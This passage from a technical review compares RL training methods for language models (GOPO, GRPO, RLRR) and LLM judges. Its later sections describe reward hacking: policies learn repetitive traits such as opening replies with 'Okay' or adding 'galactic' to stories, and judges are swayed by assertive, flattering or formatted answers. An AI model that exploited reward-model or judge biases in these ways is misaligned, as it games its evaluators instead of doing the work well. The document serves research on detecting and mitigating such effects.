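Over the same denominator, GOPO's formula is [2(G − 1) − 4(ρ − 1)]/(G − 1) = (2G + 2 − 4ρ)/(G − 1), so A = 4w − 2. Since win rates always average one half, GOPO's advantage is four times the response's win rate minus the group's mean win rate, that is, A = 4(w − 1/2).

This makes GOPO the language-model counterpart of the Pref-GRPO ablation that computed win rates from UnifiedReward's scores. The ablation divided by the standard deviation of the win rates, which is 0.327 for any strict order of eight answers, so it multiplied the same distances by 3.06, where GOPO multiplies them by 4. For a given group size, the two methods differ only in scale. This equivalence does not hold when a pairwise judge's choices are inconsistent, because no ranking can match all of them.

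Written as a sum over pairs, GOPO gives an answer 2/(G − 1) for each answer it beats and takes away the same amount for each answer that beats it. Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, write mean subtraction in the same form:

r_i − r̄ = (1/G) · Σ (r_i − r_j), summed over the other answers j

Up to a constant, GOPO replaces every gap in this sum with its sign.

Lee and colleagues keep the gaps between scores but give less weight to uncertain ones. They compare a judge's scores with known rewards on a small labelled set, turn each new score into an interval, and multiply each gap by λ/(h_i + h_j + λ), where h_i and h_j are half the widths of the two intervals and λ is a constant. In their example, three answers have interval midpoints of 0.65, 0.53 and 0.43, and the first interval is much wider than the others. Subtracting the mean gives the middle answer an advantage of −0.007.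 The weights shrink its gap to the uncertain top answer, which raises its advantage to +0.002. On reasoning tasks, their method beat the best other method that used few labels by a relative 5.2 per cent, and by 7.0 per cent on unfamiliar tasks. Unlike GOPO, which needs only the scores, it also needs those labels.

### Larger steps

GOPO's advantages are also larger than GRPO's. The numbers from 1 to G have a variance of (G² − 1)/12, and GOPO spaces its advantages 4/(G − 1) apart around zero, so their mean square is

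[16/(G − 1)²] · (G² − 1)/12 = 4(G + 1)/[3(G − 1)]

The mean square of GOPO's advantages is 1.71 for groups of eight and approaches 1.33 as groups grow, while GRPO's is always 1. The typical GOPO advantage in a group of eight is therefore √1.71 ≈ 1.31 times as large as GRPO's.

Choi and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the random part of the squared gradient grows in proportion to this mean square. For small updates, the KL divergence between the old and new policies grows with the square of the step size. At the same learning rate, each GOPO update would then produce about 71 per cent more KL divergence than a GRPO update. To reach a given KL divergence from the starting model, GOPO would need 76 per cent as many steps as GRPO if successive updates all pointed the same way, and 58 per cent as many if their directions were random.

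Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which cancels most of a constant factor. The larger advantages would then matter mainly because they weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward. With or without this cancellation, GOPO should drift faster, and Choi and colleagues report a steeper rise in KL divergence.

Wierstra and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by requiring the absolute values of their rank weights to add up to 1, so that the choice of weights would not act as a hidden change to the learning rate. A similar correction for GOPO would make the advantages range from +1.53 to −1.53 in groups of eight. These are the values GRPO gives evenly spaced scores, as in the first group in the table above. A training run with this correction would show how much of GOPO's speed comes from ranks and how much from scale.

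Choi and colleagues also expect GOPO to be more stable in very large groups. They bound the size of its gradient by a constant, while their bound for GRPO grows slowly with group size. That growth comes from a loose step in the proof, which replaces every advantage with the largest one. GRPO's squared advantages average 1, so the absolute values of the advantages average at most 1, and a constant also bounds the size of GRPO's gradient.

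### GOPO against GRPO

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each step used 128 prompts with eight answers per prompt. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, chatting, and following precise instructions. The scores came from Skywork, an open reward model, except for the smallest model on chat, where they came from another called QRM.

GOPO's policies earned higher average scores than GRPO's throughout training, on both training prompts and new ones. These scores come from the same reward model used to train the policies, so they can't show that using ranks reduces the effect of its biases. A policy that exploited a bias faster would also score higher.

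An outside judge, GPT-5, is more informative. It compared answers from the two policies after the same number of training steps, presented in random order, and picked a winner on each of five criteria: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The policy that won more criteria won the comparison. The table gives GOPO's win rate averaged over all checkpoints and three sampling temperatures (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9), which set how random the answers are.

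| Model | Summaries, % | Chat, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55 | 51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53 | 53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57 | 53 |

GOPO has a real advantage over GRPO on summaries and a small one on chat. Temperature made little difference. Choi and colleagues write that GOPO ties or wins no matter when training stops, but with the 8B model on chat, GRPO won at five of the 24 combinations of checkpoint and temperature. With the 4B model on summaries, GOPO's win rate averaged 57 per cent over the first three of ten checkpoints and 50 per cent over the last three, so GRPO may have caught up.

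All these comparisons match the number of steps, although GOPO drifts faster from the starting model. For the larger models, training ended when the GOPO policy had drifted as far as the 1.7B model did in 500 steps. Comparing policies at equal distances from the starting model, as Wu and colleagues did with P3O, is fairer when one method takes larger steps.

Choi and colleagues make one comparison that partly corrects for training speed. They compared the GOPO checkpoint that first matched GRPO's best score on new prompts, often about halfway through training, with the final GRPO policy. Across five combinations of model and task, GOPO's win rate was between 50 and 53 per cent. If ranks had made the policy exploit the reward model less, GOPO's answers should have been noticeably better at the same score. The near-ties suggest that GOPO mostly reached similar quality sooner. That still saves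 computing time, unless a higher learning rate or a weaker KL penalty would make GRPO equally fast.

IFEval tests instruction following with a program that checks requirements such as avoiding commas or staying within a length limit, so its scores don't depend on a judge's taste. At every temperature, GOPO's best checkpoint with the 1.7B model scored higher than GRPO's and came earlier in training, which is again evidence of faster learning. None of the experiments used a reward model with a known bias and counted how often the favoured trait appeared.

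### RLRR and its ranking reward model

GOPO ranks answers that a reward model has scored one by one. Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR), by Niu and colleagues, also trains a reward model to rank answers directly. This Ranking Reward Model reads four answers at a time and outputs an order, so it ranks a group of eight in two halves and never compares the best answer in one half with the best in the other. A later sorting step merges the two orders.

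The ranking model is a language model with an extra layer that predicts the order. For reasoning tasks, Niu and colleagues trained it on 25,000 examples in which correct answers always rank above wrong ones. Among answers that are all correct or all wrong, the order comes mainly from an ordinary reward model's scores. If those scores put a wrong answer above a correct one, a stronger language model supplies the order instead. The ranking model can therefore inherit the ordinary reward model's preferences where correctness doesn't determine the order.

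RLRR turns ranks into rewards in two ways. Where no checker exists, the reward is (r_max − r)/(r_max − 1), where r is the answer's rank and r_max is the lowest place. For a full ranking, this is the win rate again, running from 1 at the top to 0 at the bottom. Where a checker exists, the answer keeps its pass-or-fail reward and gets a bonus of

τ · tanh(r_max/r − 1), with τ = 0.1

For eight places, the bonuses are 0.100, 0.0995, 0.093, 0.076, 0.054, 0.032, 0.014 and 0. Niu and colleagues say this formula strongly favours the top answers, but the bonuses for first and second place are nearly equal.

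The bonus lets the policy learn from groups in which every answer is correct or every answer is wrong, which made up more than 60 per cent of all groups late in GRPO training. But in such a group the ranking model alone determines the update. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation as usual, even a bonus of 0.1 becomes an advantage of 1.12 for the top answer. RLRR then clips advantages so that a correct answer never gets less than −0.001 and a wrong one never gets more than +0.001. This prevents the ranking model from substantially penalizing correct answers, but it can still determine which correct answers the policy learns to prefer.

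On eight mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5B model averaged 53.4 per cent with GRPO, 55.4 with the bonus and 55.5 with pure ranks. An 8B model averaged 62.9, 65.9 and 64.1 respectively. A control experiment casts doubt on how much of these gains came from the ranking model. When Niu and colleagues kept correct answers above wrong ones but otherwise ranked the answers at random, the average on four benchmarks rose from GRPO's 36.3 to 37.5. The ranking model reached 38.0, so about 70 per cent of the gain needed no information about quality beyond correctness. GRPO already favours correct answers over wrong ones, so the clipping may account for much of that part of the gain. The gain also depended on the number of answers per prompt. It was 1.0 point with eight and disappeared with sixteen.

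For open-ended writing, Niu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with pure ranks and tested it on WritingBench, where a separate model grades the texts.

| Reward model | Trained on scores | Trained on ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 72.88 | 73.64 |
| URM | 73.12 | 74.71 |
| Ranking Reward Model | – | 81.33 |

The first two rows isolate the effect of ranks, which added 0.76 and 1.59 points. The new ranking model added another 6.62, so the judge mattered more than the form of the reward, as in Pref-GRPO's ablation. Judging answers together may have helped, but so may the ranking model's training data, since Niu and colleagues didn't train a model on the same data to score answers one at a time. The WritingBench results also don't include answer lengths, so we can't rule out that the policy simply learned a style that the grading model scores highly.

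Niu and colleagues didn't test RLRR against a known bias either, but they describe verbosity as a bias inherent in reward models and counter it with a separate rule. The rule sorts correct answers by length, in steps of 2,048 tokens, before the reward model's order applies. Without it, answers averaged 6,317 tokens instead of 6,013, and accuracy was almost the same, at 47.2 per cent compared with 47.1. Ranking alone therefore didn't prevent answers from growing longer with little benefit.

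## Pairwise judges distracted by style

In GOPO, a reward model scores each answer on its own, and a program then compares the scores. The judges in Pairwise-RL and Pref-GRPO read two candidates together and give a single verdict. People call both procedures pairwise comparison, but the algebra of cancellation applies only to separate scores, where subtracting one from the other removes the prompt-level offset. A joint verdict has no such offset to remove because the judge never produces two scores. The algebra also can't be used to predict how strongly a trait such as a confident tone will influence that verdict.

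When a judge compares answers in pairs, it can prefer A to B and B to C, but not A to C. This cannot happen when preferences come from differences between fixed scores. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested for this inconsistency in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, using answers from UltraFeedback. They found it in 10.8 per cent of cases with a Llama 3 judge of 8 billion parameters, and in 7.6 per cent with one of 70 billion.

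### The distractor experiments

Their main experiments measure how much a judge's verdict depends on things it has been told to ignore. They define a distractor feature as a trait that is irrelevant to the stated criterion and leaves an answer equally good by it. They use three: assertiveness, prolixity (long-winded, complicated language) and sycophancy (flattery and excessive politeness).

For example, one answer in their data claims that 15 people boarded a bus at the terminal, when the correct number is 38. The assertive version reads, "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus at the terminal." A language model rewrote the answers under instructions to change the tone and leave any mistakes in place.

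In the fixed-quality design, only the style changes. Tripathi and colleagues applied it to two datasets:

- IFEval-TweakSet, which they adapted from an existing test of instruction following, has 400 prompts. Each contains a question and three formatting rules that a program can check. The original answer and its restyled version both follow all three rules, so the right verdict is a tie.
- MT-Bench has 80 open-ended questions with answers from six language models. No program can check these answers, so the team first recorded which of two answers the judge preferred. They then added a distractor to the losing answer and asked again. If the judge now preferred that answer, they counted a flip.

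The four judges were a small and a large model from each of the Llama and Qwen families. When comparing pairs, they could choose either answer or declare a tie, and Tripathi and colleagues combined the results from both orders of presentation. When scoring answers one at a time, they used a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives percentages, with the flips averaged over the three distractors.

| Judge | Flips on MT-Bench, separate scores | Flips on MT-Bench, pairs | Ties at equal quality, separate scores | Ties at equal quality, pairs |
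|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3 | 32.8 | 84.6 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8 | 37.8 | 93.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2 | 38.0 | 86.5 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9 | 32.3 | 88.0 | 7.3 |

On average, distractors flipped about 35 per cent of the pairwise verdicts and 9 per cent of the verdicts based on scoring each answer separately. The three distractors were about equally effective, and the large judges were no more resistant than the small ones. A flip may correct a wrong verdict, but flattery or a firmer tone still shouldn't turn a third of losing answers into winners.

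### Why equal answers are the hardest case

When two answers are equally good, a judge that has to pick a winner must base its choice on some other difference. Suppose a judge's bias toward confident language adds 0.2 points on the seven-point scale. Two equally good answers might score 6.0 and 6.2, which both round to 6. But if the judge compares them and has to pick one, the confident answer wins every time, and the size of the bias makes no difference, as with GOPO's ranks.

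Tripathi and colleagues allowed ties, but the judges rarely declared one. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found similar behaviour in two small GPT models on 29 tasks with closely matched answers. When the models scored the answers separately, the average gaps were only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, but they still picked winners when comparing them in pairs. On about half the tasks, at least 94 per cent of 50 repeated verdicts agreed. Either the models detected small differences in quality that their scores didn't reflect, or something else about the answers influenced their choices.

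Speech judges show the effect with silence, which is easy to measure. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), researchers added a second of silence to each end of a recording. The scores from one judge, UniSRM, hardly changed, but when it compared the two versions, it preferred the padded one only 6.9 per cent of the time. Other judges gave mixed results or many ties, so this bias against added silence isn't universal.

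### How much of the robustness is coarseness

Distractors may have less effect on scores from 1 to 7 because the scale is too coarse to reflect them. It would then miss small differences in quality as well. Coarseness also makes it harder for a distractor to reverse a ranking. If one answer scores 5 and the other 6, raising the lower score by one point only produces a tie, and reversing the ranking takes two points.

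Tripathi and colleagues write that they averaged the seven possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. These averages are fractional and would almost never be exactly equal, so the high tie rates suggest that the team rounded the scores before comparing them.

Coarse scores hide real differences between answers. In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5 scored answers separately and gave both the same score in 3,662 pairs where one was better according to the reference labels. When GPT-5 compared the answers in each of these pairs directly, it picked the better one 78.5 per cent of the time. Its accuracy rose from 66.3 per cent for small differences in quality to 94.1 per cent for large ones.

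*PersEvalBench* (2026) shows the same trade-off in a test of whether assistants use a user's history appropriately, using 403 pairs with a known better answer. When five judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, they ranked 63.0 per cent of the pairs correctly, tied on 35.9 per cent and put 1.1 per cent in the wrong order. Direct comparison was right 89.0 per cent of the time and wrong about 11 per cent. Breaking the ties at random would have raised the accuracy of separate scoring to only about 81 per cent, so direct comparison added information, but it also put many more pairs in the wrong order than the original scores did.

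Tripathi and colleagues used a variable-quality design to test whether absolute scores are merely insensitive. For each prompt in IFEval-TweakSet, they produced one answer that followed all three formatting rules and three that broke one, two or all of them. They then made only the worse answers more assertive. The two large judges had to rank the compliant answer higher.

Without the assertive tone, both methods usually ranked the answers correctly, especially when the worse answer broke several rules. Adding the tone sharply reduced pairwise accuracy when the worse answer broke one or two rules, but left the accuracy of the absolute scores about the same. The absolute scale was therefore fine enough to detect a broken rule, so its robustness can't come entirely from missing differences of this size. But breaking one rule out of three is a fairly large fault, and the experiment doesn't test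 subtler ones.

Tripathi and colleagues recommend absolute scoring for correctness and instruction following, and warn against pairwise verdicts when the answers differ little in quality. That warning depends on the consequences of a tie. If a developer has to choose one of two answers, a tie means choosing at random and possibly losing a real improvement. In group-relative training, a group of ties leaves the policy unchanged, but if the judge picks the more assertive candidate each time, the policy learns to be assertive. In such training, missing a small improvement does less harm than repeatedly rewarding an irrelevant trait.

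This benefit doesn't extend to every method that scores answers separately. A Bradley–Terry reward model gives fractional scores, so a slight bias toward confident language still separates two equally good answers. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can then turn that slight difference into a large advantage. The tie rates in the table are evidence about language models that grade on a short scale, where rounding can remove such small differences. Reward models of the usual kind don't round their scores.

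### The Comparative Trap

In an earlier experiment, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024, *The Comparative Trap*) tested separate scores without rounding on 319 adversarial pairs from LLMBar, a test for judges. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't. In one pair, the instruction is to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner. The other lists nine applications, which looks more thorough but isn't the single example requested.

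They also used 1,131 human judgments of ordinary answers from MT-Bench. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human choice, in per cent. PREPAIR is their proposed remedy.

| Judge | LLMBar, separate | LLMBar, pairs | LLMBar, PREPAIR | MT-Bench, separate | MT-Bench, pairs | MT-Bench, PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
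| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 52.3 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

Every judge did better on MT-Bench and worse on LLMBar when it compared answers in pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 36.1 per cent is well below chance, so the attractive but wrong answers misled it.

On LLMBar, the separate scores were probability-weighted averages, so rounding can't explain their advantage. Superficial traits seem to have influenced the judges more when they read the answers together than when they scored them separately. But the effect shrinks as the judges improve, from a gap of 16.3 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 1.9 points, or six pairs, for GPT-4o.

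Rounding doesn't fully explain why pairwise judging does better on ordinary answers. Separate scores could tie on MT-Bench, which put them at a disadvantage, so Jeong and colleagues ran another test on 358 ordinary pairs from RewardBench, again with probability-weighted scores. Pairwise judging still did better, by 12.3 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 3.6 for GPT-4o. Seeing both answers helps a judge notice what one lacks, and this outweighs the distraction when the worse answer wasn't designed to be attractive.

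A policy in training is closer to the adversarial case, because it learns to produce more of whatever the judge rewards. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers may therefore overstate its accuracy on the policy's answers later in training.

Jeong and colleagues also asked a pairwise judge to explain its choices, and read 100 explanations that ended in a wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the flaw in the worse answer but chosen it anyway. Their remedy, PREPAIR, therefore has the judge analyze each answer without seeing the other, then read both answers with the two analyses and choose. This takes an extra call for each answer, but a developer can reuse the analysis whenever that answer appears in another comparison.

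To test whether the separation matters, they had the judge write the same kind of analysis for each answer while seeing both. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached only 37.6 per cent on LLMBar this way, compared with 54.2 per cent with PREPAIR. GPT-4o, a stronger judge, reached 86.2 per cent with both methods, so it gained nothing from analysing the answers in isolation.

### Newer judges

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models as judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5. They made small changes to texts about images and to images generated from prompts. Some changes introduced a real error, such as a misspelled shop sign, while others were harmless, such as a paraphrase. The table shows how often a change affected the judgment when the judges had simple instructions. Each range covers the four judges. For pairs with a real error,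 a judgment counts as affected only if the judge chose the original.

| Change | Separate scores, % | Pairs, % |
|---|---|---|
| Real error in a text | 56–68 | 77–87 |
| Harmless change to a text | 50–57 | 82–87 |
| Real error in an image | 45–54 | 64–69 |
| Harmless change to an image | 32–45 | 65–80 |

Khan and colleagues recommend pairwise comparison because it misses fewer errors. But in pairwise comparisons, the judges reacted to harmless changes about as often as they caught real errors, and for images slightly more often. With separate scores, every judge reacted more often to real errors than to harmless changes, though sometimes only slightly more. When one output contains a real error, a pairwise judge usually prefers the other, but its choice of a winner is hardly any evidence that the difference between the two matters. The pattern that Tripathi and colleagues found in open models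 from 2024 therefore persists in much stronger ones.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, makes the strongest case for pairwise judging. He measured how consistently different judges rank a set of AI systems, on a scale where 1 means the choice of judge makes no difference. With unlimited test questions, a single judge scoring answers from 0 to 5 would reach between 0.60 and 0.79, depending on the benchmark. A single judge comparing answers in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders, would reach 0.99. But this measures agreement, and judges that all favour confident prose will agree about which system is best.

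Another approach is to train the judge so that its scores for individual answers agree with its pairwise verdicts. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *FairJudge* as the last of three training stages for a model with 8 billion parameters. The model matched human labels on 76.8 per cent of a test set, compared with 74.5 per cent without that stage. Consistency doesn't guarantee fairness, since style could influence both kinds of judgment equally.

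### What swapping the order removes

Judging two answers together also allows position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the judge's input, which can't occur when the answers are scored separately. In Anand's data, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. Other judges favour the second answer. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons in which Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different verdicts when the order changed. It chose whichever answer came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such cases and a much weaker positional preference.

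The usual remedy is to ask twice, with the answers in both orders, and average. Let D be the judge's preference for answer A over answer B apart from any effect of order, and let s be the bonus for coming first. The judge's leaning towards A is then

- D + s when A comes first
- D − s when A comes second

The average is D, whatever the value of s. The bonus can differ between pairs, as long as it is the same in both orders of each pair. Anand found that the advantage of coming first varied between systems and reached 25 points for one. Subtracting 8.6 points from every result would therefore leave large errors, while judging each pair in both orders removes them.

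Style is part of D, because an answer keeps its style when the order is swapped. Suppose A is better by 0.5, coming first is worth 0.8, and an assertive tone is worth 1.0. The table shows how strongly the judge favours A, with negative numbers meaning it favours B.

| | A first | A second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither answer is assertive | +1.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Only B is assertive | +0.3 | −1.3 | −0.5 |

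Averaging over both orders recovers the true difference in quality unless the worse answer has an assertive tone. The average then favours that answer, because averaging removes the position bias but not the judge's bias towards the tone. Tripathi and colleagues had judges compare every pair in both orders, and distractors still flipped a third of the verdicts.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured both biases in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. To test for style bias, it gave them pairs with the same content, one version in plain prose and the other formatted with headings and lists. The share of verdicts for the formatted version exceeded the share for plain prose by 0.10 for GPT-4o and by 0.40 to 0.76 for the other four. Judging in both orders changed this difference by no more than 0.06. Two human annotators chose the formatted version 57 per cent of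 the time in a sample of 30 pairs, while four of the judges chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time, so readability doesn't explain most of the preference.

Anand and *BayesJudge* show that the order of the answers still matters for some judges when the answers differ, as candidates in training nearly always do. Soumik found almost no position bias, at most 0.04 on the same kind of scale, and concludes that it is now negligible, but he used identical answers, which a judge can easily recognise as a tie.

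The method of combining the verdicts from the two orders also matters. Xu and colleagues averaged the probabilities in Pairwise-RL, which keeps some information even when the verdicts disagree. Soumik instead declared a tie whenever they disagreed, which lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4 to 62.3 per cent on LLMBar, where one answer is always better. The drop doesn't mean the judge became more biased, because a judge that chooses by position is right in one of the two orders. It therefore gets half of those pairs right when asked once, but none when disagreements count as ties.

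To reduce judges' preference for formatting, Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before judging them. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, but most of it remained.

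## A bias that spread through group-relative training

A reward model's bias does more damage the longer a policy trains on the model's scores, because the policy learns to produce more of whatever scores higher. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) followed this process in two tasks. In one, the policy read a counsellor's conversation with a patient and wrote the counsellor's next reply, and the reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' judgments of such replies. In the other, the policy wrote short stories, and the reward model had learned from people's choices between stories.

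Both reward models were Bradley–Terry models, and both runs trained the language model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps. Each step used 32 prompts with 16 answers per prompt. An answer's advantage was its score minus the group's mean score, which cancels any offset shared by all answers to a prompt. Baldo and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which enlarges small score differences when answers nearly tie, so that effect can't explain the results.

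Two outside benchmarks measured quality. In MindEval, the policy counsels 50 simulated patients, and a judge model rates each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. In EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a judge model grades 96 stories to produce a score out of 100. The reward model's scores kept rising in both runs, but the benchmark scores peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 for counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 for stories.

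The policies also became repetitive. On conversations outside the training data, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. Almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The score on MindEval's criterion for replies that sound natural and avoid formulas fell from 3.29 at the run's peak to an average of 2.52 over the last 50 steps. This drop accounts for about half of the decline across the five criteria.

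Starting most replies with "Okay" is harmful, even though starting a single reply that way isn't, so a reward model that scores one reply at a time can't detect the problem.

### Why subtracting the mean didn't help

Suppose a trait adds δ to an answer's score, a share p of the policy's answers have the trait, and the answers are otherwise equally good. The trait then raises the group's mean score by δp on average. An answer with the trait scores δ(1 − p) above the mean, and an answer without it scores δp below.

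To see what the policy learns from this, let a single parameter z control the trait, with p = 1/(1 + e^−z). The derivative of an answer's log-probability with respect to z is 1 − p if the answer has the trait and −p if it doesn't. Multiplying each derivative by the advantage and averaging over both kinds of answer gives the gradient:

p · δ(1 − p) · (1 − p) + (1 − p) · (−δp) · (−p) = δp(1 − p)

| Share with the trait | Advantage with it | Advantage without it | Gradient |
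|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.99δ | −0.01δ | 0.0099δ |
| 10% | +0.90δ | −0.10δ | 0.09δ |
| 50% | +0.50δ | −0.50δ | 0.25δ |
| 60% | +0.40δ | −0.60δ | 0.24δ |
| 99% | +0.01δ | −0.99δ | 0.0099δ |

(In groups of 16, all these figures shrink to 15/16 of their size, because each answer's own score is part of the mean.)

The gradient is small when the trait is rare, largest when half of the answers have it, and small again when nearly all do. At 60 per cent, the share for "Okay" at the end of the run, the gradient is still 96 per cent of its maximum. If the bonus had stayed the same, further training would have pushed the share higher.

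The bias cancels fully only when p is 0 or 1. If no answer has the trait, none gets the bonus, and if every answer has it, they all get the same bonus, which subtracting the mean removes. But when every story contains "galactic", the scores also don't push the policy to drop the word, because each story is compared only with others that contain it. If the policy does occasionally write a story without the word, that story scores below the rest of its group, and training makes such stories even rarer. A KL penalty could still pull the policy back towards its starting point.

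Subtracting the mean reward reduces noise in the gradient without changing its average, so it helps the policy learn to earn a bonus for "Okay" just as it helps the policy learn to write better replies.

### Traits that earn nothing themselves

Baldo and colleagues didn't test whether "Okay" itself raises an answer's score, for example by adding it to existing answers and rescoring them. The word may only accompany something else that the reward model scores highly. The algebra holds in either case if δ is the average difference in score between answers with the trait and answers without it. The gradient δp(1 − p) is then the covariance between an answer's score and whether it has the trait.

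Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a more general rule. A training step multiplies the probability of each answer by some factor ω. If s measures how much of a trait an answer has, the policy's average level of that trait changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

This is part of the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. It can account for a change only after the fact, because ω depends on what the update did. But it shows that a trait can spread without causing any of the reward, as long as it tends to occur in answers whose probability rises.

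They demonstrated this with an unbiased reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct. A small language model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint about which option another person had suggested. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When they were right 25 per cent of the time, which is chance level with four options, or only 10 per cent, wrong hints had almost no effect by the end of training.

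In Baldo and colleagues' experiment, the policy produced a reasoning trace before writing each story. The share of traces that named the source of the prompts, the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, grew from 1 to 59 per cent. The reward model couldn't have rewarded these mentions directly, because the traces weren't part of its input. Traces that named the forum may have led to stories with higher scores, or the change may have come from the policy's use of the same parameters for reasoning and writing.

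### Averaging makes the bonus clearer

Training on many answers averages out random errors but reinforces errors that repeat. Suppose a trait adds δ = 0.1 to an answer's score, and everything else that affects the score is independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. If two answers are equally good and only one has the trait, the difference between their scores averages 0.1 and has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The answer with the trait wins about 53 per cent of such comparisons, so the bias is almost impossible to detect in any one of them.

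Over 6,400 independent pairs, the standard error of the average difference is 1.41/80, or about 0.018. The average is still 0.1, more than five standard errors above zero. If half of the answers had the trait, a run the size of Baldo and colleagues' would produce that many pairs in about 25 steps.

The same happens within a group. Suppose four of eight equally good answers have the trait. Of the 28 possible pairs, both answers have it in six, neither does in six, and only one does in 16. The bonus cancels in the first 12 pairs, but in the other 16 it favours the answer with the trait, which would win every time if there were no noise.

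These 16 comparisons reuse the same eight answers, so they reduce the noise only as much as four independent pairs would. They don't reduce the bonus at all, and a larger group adds more comparisons that include the same bonus. The table shows how often the half with the trait has the higher average score when δ = 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

| Answers in group, half with the trait | Cross-comparisons | Half with the trait scores higher, % |
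|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 53 |
| 8 | 16 | 56 |
| 16 | 64 | 58 |
| 64 | 1,024 | 66 |

A larger group therefore makes this kind of bias more reliable. Evenly correlated errors don't have this effect, because they largely cancel.

### Errors that look random but aren't

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, analyse the random case. They studied judges that rate a plan for several people with conflicting wishes, such as a group holiday. If ξ is the judge's error on an answer, subtracting the group's mean leaves

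observed gap = true gap + (ξ − average ξ in the group)

If errors are independent, normally distributed and vary as much as the true quality, an answer whose true quality is one standard deviation from the group's mean gets an advantage with the right sign about 86 per cent of the time in groups of eight and 84 per cent in groups of 64. A larger group doesn't help, because each answer keeps its own error, but independent errors average out over many groups.

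Their measurements suggest that real errors may be less harmless. They took 60 plans and produced 55 rewritten versions of each, changing the order of topics or the wording but not the content. Gemini-3-Flash, one of the three judges, gave the same text the same score every time, but its scores for rewritten versions of a plan varied, with a variance of up to 1.72 on a ten-point scale. Its error was therefore a fixed function of the text. If the judge scores a certain order of topics higher on many prompts, a policy can learn to use that order.

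Developers can prevent such an error if they control its cause. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training the language model Beam with GRPO and a judge that compared each new answer with a fixed reference answer. The developers put all of Beam's answers to a given prompt in the same position, either first or second. A bonus for coming first then applies to all of the group's answers or to none of them, so it cancels. Alternating the order within a group would have given the bonus to only some of the answers and added noise. Developers can't hold a phrase such as "Okay" constant in this way, because the policy controls how often it appears.

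### The same bonus on many prompts

A bias spreads faster if it favours the same trait on many prompts, because the policy uses the same parameters for all of them. If a reward model favoured "galactic" on half of the prompts and penalised it on the other half, much of the effect on how often the policy uses the word would cancel. A consistent bonus adds up across prompts, and the policy can also start using the word on prompts where it received no bonus.

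OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case in ChatGPT, whose models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI traced much of the habit to a reward for "Nerdy", an optional personality with a playful style. Its staff compared answers to the same problem with and without the two words, and those with the words received higher rewards on average in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they examined. A prompt-level offset can't explain this, since both sets of answers were to the same problems.

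The reward applied only when the instructions asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions of the two words rose in almost the same proportion when they didn't. OpenAI also found many examples with the two words in the data it used to train GPT-5.5 by imitation. Such data includes some of a model's own answers, so a habit rewarded in one stage of training can be imitated in the next.

Removing the reward sets δ to zero, which stops the push towards the trait but doesn't push against it, so a habit that has already spread can persist. OpenAI therefore also filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit when the model is used in Codex, its coding tool.

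### Length has no saturation point

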